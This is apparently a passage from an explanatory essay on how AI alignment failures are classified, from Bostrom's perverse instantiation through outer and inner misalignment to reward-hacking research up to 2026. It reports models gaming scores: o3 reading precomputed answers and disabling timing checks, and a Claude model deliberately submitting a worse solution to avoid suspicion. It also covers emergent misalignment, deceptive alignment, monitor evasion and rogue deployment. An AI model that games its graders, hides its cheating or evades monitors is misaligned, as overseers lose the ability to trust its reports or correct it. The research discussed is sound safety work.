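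The people with paralyzed faces could not tell which developer was responsible. "Perverse instantiation" describes the outcome they suffered, while the later terms refer to the mistake in training. Read strictly, Bostrom's definition covers only case A, because the developer in case B never asked for smiles. However, his example of the misread letter is closer to case B.

The match fails in the other direction too. Suppose the AI in case A, rewarded for any smile, happened to learn to care only about telling good jokes. The reward would be just as wrong, and the AI's goal would differ from the one the reward describes, but the AI would have no reason to tamper with anyone's face.

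### Where wireheading belongs

Wireheading, which Bostrom counts as perverse instantiation, is also hard to place among the later terms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into exploiting a mistake in the reward function and tampering with the process that computes the reward. But in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that reward tampering "can be thought of as a kind of goal misgeneralization". People want the AI to learn the goals they reward, and it instead learns that it could get more reward by taking over the mechanism that provides it.

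Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does its tricks, but the grown bear realizes that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands. They then argue that tampering is the uniquely correct way for a clever reward-seeking AI to generalize. Every past success ended with a high number in a certain place in the computer's memory, so putting high numbers there directly fits the whole history. It is odd to call this misgeneralization if the AI has generalized correctly, but "reward" can mean either the rule that the developers wrote or the number in memory. Tampering scores badly on the first, which makes it look like case B, and as high as possible on the second, which makes it look like case A.

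The sources also describe somewhat different machines. Bostrom describes programmers who make reward the AI's final goal, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe people who use reward to teach other goals. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, a 2022 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo put tampering in its own category because neither of the usual ones seemed right. He doubted that bad goals would often originate from tampering, since he expected such a complicated plan only from an agent that was already misaligned.

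### A quiz for researchers

In January 2023 Rohin Shah, who led the anti-expert paper, described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In his scenario, an AI writes changes to computer programs and earns reward when human programmers accept, or merge, a change. During training the humans always judge correctly whether a change is useful. Once in use, the AI builds farms where it forces people to merge useless changes all day. A majority of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

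Shah then told them the same story but added that the AI had known it was in training, and had written useful code to win people's trust while already planning the farms. This time almost everyone called it inner misalignment. The two answers cannot both be right, because the longer story is a specific case of the shorter one.

He argued that the usual definitions compare the AI's behavior with the intended reward, but nobody knows what reward the AI "would have" received in situations that never came up in training. If the reward is a programmer's judgment of how useful a change is, the farms score badly and the failure is inner, but if it is whatever makes a human click "merge", they score well and the failure is outer. The training records fit both interpretations. CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is code that returns a definite value wherever the coin is.

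Shah and colleagues had run into this difficulty with a real system. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization, in which the model had seen mostly innocent questions and learned to be informative whatever the question. But they left the case open, because OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness first, and the raters might have rewarded that answer.

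One reader of the quiz replied that developers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward function or asking the raters. The reader thought the real problem was that a hypothetical reward has no effect on the network, and Shah agreed that this was another reason for doubt. For example, if the fake grins are removed from case A, everyone who smiles in training is content. The camera and the careful raters then give exactly the same rewards, and training can produce the same network. The cases differ only in how the camera and the raters would have scored a paralyzed face that never appeared in training.

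Shah also considered asking only whether the feedback in training was bad. The answer depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding useful code, both stories are inner failures. If the code must also be written for the right reasons, the longer story is an outer failure, because the humans rewarded code that the AI wrote to deceive them. He concluded that people should stop sorting arbitrary failures this way and use the distinction, if at all, for planning. They would decide what good feedback is, provide it, then look for new situations where the AI would still act badly. He was less sure that researchers remain confused when they have time to think, since those he quizzed changed their minds quickly in discussion.

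Ngo's post had offered several ways to distinguish outer from inner failures. The simplest classifies competent misbehavior as an outer failure if it scores high on the original reward and an inner one if it scores low. Ngo acknowledged that this distinction blurs when the new situation is very unlike training, which is when failures matter most. He therefore suggested classifying failures by cause. A failure is outer if it comes from wrong rewards during training, and inner if it comes from the network's own tendency to generalize in one direction. One could measure the role of the training rewards by how much they would have to change to prevent the misbehavior. By that standard, the two smile cases without fake grins are the same failure, which seems right.

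Since both factors shape everything a network does, Ngo treats this as a matter of degree. He applies the same idea to a system's goals, which he defines by its internal estimates of how good various outcomes are. For a system that keeps learning while in use, he asks how easily new feedback can change its goals. He calls a failure outer if better feedback could have corrected those goals before a catastrophe.

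### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to the decomposition. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes the plan it encourages: write an objective so good that a very intelligent agent could safely maximize it, then make the agent care about only that objective. Turner thinks that neither step is necessary and that each may be harder than the whole problem. He compares reward to a chisel. It changes a network a little at a time, and it doesn't have to resemble the goal the network should end up with, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal.

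Turner takes his main evidence from human behavior. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing the activity of the reward circuits in his brain, although those circuits helped to form his loyalty to his friends. Turner contrasts him with a patient in a 1986 medical report who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode. She spent whole days doing so and lost interest in her husband and children. Turner concludes that human values are inner alignment failures with respect to human reward, and he considers this fortunate.

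This bears directly on Bostrom's examples. Turner conjectures that edge instantiation, where the best-scoring option is a bizarre extreme, arises only for an agent that aims at high evaluations. On this view, an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for a plan that fools the grader of diamond plans. He writes that rewarding an AI when it makes you smile is "obviously" doomed if the reward has to express the goal, but that nobody knows what such training would produce.

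Turner is right that a wrong reward need not lead to the matching wrong goal, but the cars on the ramp show a limit to his argument. Pan and colleagues' agents did not have to care about evaluations for training to find the loophole, because they could try parking the cars in the simulator and earn reward for it. An AI can't try paralyzing every face on Earth during training, so whether it would do so later depends on what it learned to value. On that question, Turner's account of reward as a chisel leaves the developer with the problem of case B. He offers no method for instilling the right values, and says that he is not trying to.

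Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with the title of Turner's essay but defends the inner-outer distinction for one kind of system. The reward in such a system depends only on what the AI does, not on what it is thinking, and the AI chooses plans using a learned estimate of their value, which is separate from the reward. Byrnes calls it an outer failure when this AI is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. In the inner case the reward already tracks the desired behavior, so swapping it for another reward based on behavior would only make things worse. Both stories in Shah's quiz describe inner failures by this test, because the humans never rewarded a useless change during training.

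The test stops working once developers also reward or punish the AI's thoughts, for instance by reading its internal states, because a reward can then be wrong about the AI's reasons as well as its behavior. Byrnes also points out that wireheading is a problem even when developers reward only behavior. If the AI's estimates come to predict reward perfectly, they will rate a plan to hack the reward very highly, and if they don't, the AI is inner misaligned by definition. He would rather set aside the inner and outer labels here and ask whether each change to the AI's estimates brings them closer to what the designers intended.

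## Whether the category fits language models, 2023 to 2026

Large language models can usually infer what their designers want, which the simulated cars on the ramp and the agent that ran past the coin could not do. Developers first train these models to predict huge amounts of human-written text, then train them further to be useful. People could make a short, loosely worded request to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and generally get what they meant. This ability reopened Davis's question of whether a machine that understands people could still fail them in the way Bostrom described.

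### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

Later that year the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, should now expect alignment to be easier than it had thought. He distinguished specifying human values from making an AI care about them. By specifying values, he meant having a function that people can consult and that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. He thought MIRI's researchers had presented both problems as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first.

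Barnett's evidence included parables that Yudkowsky and Soares had used. In one by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and the wish-granting machine throws her out of the building. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as fairly realistic for fiction about AI. GPT-4 seldom misreads a request like that, and it gives reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett expected that developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the missing function for judging outcomes. He noted that a machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 reports its judgments when asked.

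Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He said he had always distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the preferences. Soares, like Bostrom before him, had written that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, but asked how anyone would use this to solve a major part of the problem. One critic compared a program that asks GPT-4 what is good to one that phones a stranger. Another participant answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas an AI built around a language model could use the model's understanding throughout its reasoning.

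Soares also objected to Barnett's claim about specification, arguing that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas do not single out anything that a superintelligence could safely optimize. This is the edge instantiation problem again, since a judge who is reliable about ordinary outcomes may be wrong about the bizarre one that scores highest. Barnett thought this set the bar too high. In his essay about the burning building, Yudkowsky had said the missing information was in an ordinary person's judgments, and GPT-4 came close to reproducing those. But Soares's objection stands, because an ordinary person has never had to judge the options that a superintelligence would search through.

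Barnett and MIRI's side also disagreed about a slogan from an essay by Bensinger, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". MIRI's side took it to mean that the hard part had always been making the AI care. Barnett pointed out that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about the function its programmers wrote, which it maximizes, and is indifferent only to what they meant to write. His reading is fair, and it also fits Bostrom's smiling and happiness examples. It implies that a better specification would have helped, provided that whatever the programmers specify becomes the AI's goal, which training does not guarantee.

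### Goals in plain language

Also in 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that "language agents" lower the risk of catastrophe. These are programs that use a language model to plan and act on goals stated in ordinary sentences. They reasoned that nobody has to translate a goal into a reward function, and that the model interprets the goal using its understanding of morality.

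In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) draws on their argument and adds a small test. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In Russell's version, the machine gives every living person tumors to speed up its drug trials. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies, and when Thorstad suggested giving people tumors, it refused because the point of a cure was to save lives and prevent suffering.

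The answer shows that GPT-4o can tell a literal goal from an intended one, but Bostrom's AI with the electrodes could have given the same answer. A better test is a task in which a model can get a high score by doing something it knows the user does not want.

### Cheating with the user's intention in view

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, describes several such tasks. In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated. The code also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the running time. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user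 wanted.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in a second set, where o3 could read the whole scoring function, and it occurred in every run of one task in that set. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although it may have recognized the story as contrived. Human testers could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

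o3's behavior is much closer than the racing boat's to that of Bostrom's AI, which knows what people meant but disregards it. But nobody gave o3 a final goal of scoring well, and it received no reward in METR's tests. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried the behavior over to similar tasks. The cheating was easy to spot because o3 described its methods openly and its programs usually failed in obvious ways.

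METR warns that using a second model as a monitor and penalizing the cheating it detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring code and then closing them.

The problem persisted into mid-2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects findings on several developers' models. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Anthropic documented a case in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

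### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Cheating on programming tests is mostly a nuisance, but a model may learn broader misbehavior from it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misbehavior "emergent misalignment". In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of spread in models that had learned to hack rewards in the company's training environments.

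A possible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to treat getting the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. Developers can partly counter this with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable so that using it is no longer disobedient. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere.

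Other experiments found less misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, saw low rates in their 2026 experiments, with error bars too wide to conclude much about inoculation prompting. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, the model learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become malicious in general. That experiment used reinforcement learning alone, while MacDiarmid's team had also trained its models on synthetic documents, which may account for part of the difference.

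### Pleasing the grader

Bostrom's wireheading AI has reward as its final goal, but a model can cheat without having that goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on that. His examples show that either can occur without the other.

| | Reasons about reward | Does not reason about reward |
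|---|---|---|
| Hacks | Rigs the tests because it concludes that this will score higher | The racing boat going in circles |
| Behaves as intended | Considers rigging the tests but expects a grader to catch it | Simply solves the task |

A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to catch it is hard to identify, since it acts exactly like a model that wants to do the task. Højmark and colleagues, who include Meinke, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature *f* of computer code, such as double quotation marks, and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If *R* is the share of answers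 that contain *f*, then

gap = R(grader wants f, developer doesn't) − R(developer wants f, grader doesn't)

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues had described only one party's preference at a time. This didn't work, because a model that learns what one party likes may infer that the others like it too.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. It changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users and the developer, or between either of them and a fictional EU law, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

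Another test looked at honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. After reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended on what it thought the grader would reward. The documents did not teach it to lie, because it was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of them.

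This complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization. If contented people who do not smile were added to the training data, an AI that values only smiles would lose points, but an AI that aims at whatever the raters reward would adapt and keep its full score. Reward-seeking also doesn't fit neatly on one side of the division that Shah's quiz had already called into question. A reward-seeker resembles a case of goal misgeneralization while the grader rewards the right things, but it has a reason to exploit the misspecified reward wherever the grader makes a mistake.

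It is still unclear whether these models have reward as a final goal. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it seeks approval either for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and their method cannot distinguish the two. Nearly all of their evidence that reward-seeking increases during ordinary training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That result could mean that Olmo is not a reward-seeker or that the documents failed to change its beliefs in a usable way, a difficulty that Højmark and colleagues acknowledge for any new model.

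Turner had argued that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Researchers have since begun to ask when it does become the goal. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward starts out rare. It hypothesizes that variety in training favors such reasoning, presumably because working out what the grader will reward helps in every environment, unlike tricks specific to one. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate, however rare it was at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the argument about what training can be expected to produce.

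### Old terms with new meanings

Hubinger still divides the problem into outer and inner alignment, but he has changed what the terms mean. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Under his 2020 definition, o3's stolen answer would be an outer alignment failure, because even perfect training on that scoring code would favor stealing the answer. Under his 2025 description, developers have not really met the outer problem yet, because a person can still read the transcript and see that the model stole the answer.

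Elsewhere, the vocabulary of reward and goals has become standard. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization", and Thorstad uses nearly the same two terms.

Meanwhile, written aims have returned in a different form. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* points out that a model can follow such a text only if it already understands words like "helpful" and "harmless". Models now get that understanding from human writing. In 2014 Bostrom thought the obstacle was translating such words into code. Anthropic does not need to translate them, but it uses the constitution in training, which may still fail to make those words the model's goals. The constitution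 makes some allowance for this by having Claude generally give priority to not undermining human oversight when aims conflict, because Claude's values may be flawed in ways nobody has noticed.

### From a flawed goal to a catastrophe

Stealing test answers is far less extreme than putting electrodes in everyone's brain. Bostrom connected a flawed goal to catastrophe partly through instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes agents likely to seize it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

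An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to take over the world. Thorstad argues that to have such a reason, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. He sees no example of goal misgeneralization that comes close to this, and expects errors to shrink as models train on more varied material.

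Alex Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that seems to support the other side. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with several states to choose from. Shuffling the rewards among all the states puts the highest one in the room more often than on shutdown. In this sense, most reward functions favor staying on and, more generally, keeping options open. Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now choose Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that those states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behavior. He adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what a shuffled version would favor.

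His treatment of the theorem is more persuasive than his use of GPT-4o. He reports that GPT-4o could explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake in a game about opening chests, and he takes this as a sign that a language model is unlikely to hoard them. But in METR's tests, o3 could explain that its plan went against the user's wishes, and it had come up with the plan anyway.

Hubinger's essay gives a stronger answer because it relies on what future training will reward, not on how many possible goals favor power. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit. Those tasks reward gathering resources and influence, so enough training on them should produce agents that pursue long-term goals coherently. Most such agents would have a motive for deceptive alignment. From then on, rewards based on results would not shape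 the agents' hidden goals, which could be arbitrarily bad. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic, and he still considers it the most worrying.

This argument explains how an AI might come to seek power even if no one chose a goal that calls for it. It does not fully answer Thorstad, since a human chief executive also gathers resources and influence, usually without wanting to rule the world. It holds only if training rewards gathering resources and influence but fails to instill similar restraint. Hubinger says developers had not yet done much training of this kind by late 2025, and that current models seemed to him fairly well aligned.

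METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This is serious, but a rogue deployment that people can still find and shut down is not a malignant failure in Bostrom's sense.

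The last step to catastrophe is a failure that cannot be reversed. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in the publication Transformer, has written that alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He thinks progress is too smooth and new models too expensive for any single model to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also values being able to improve safeguards from one model to the next. But he says developers are still working "on easy mode", because their models are not yet really superhuman.
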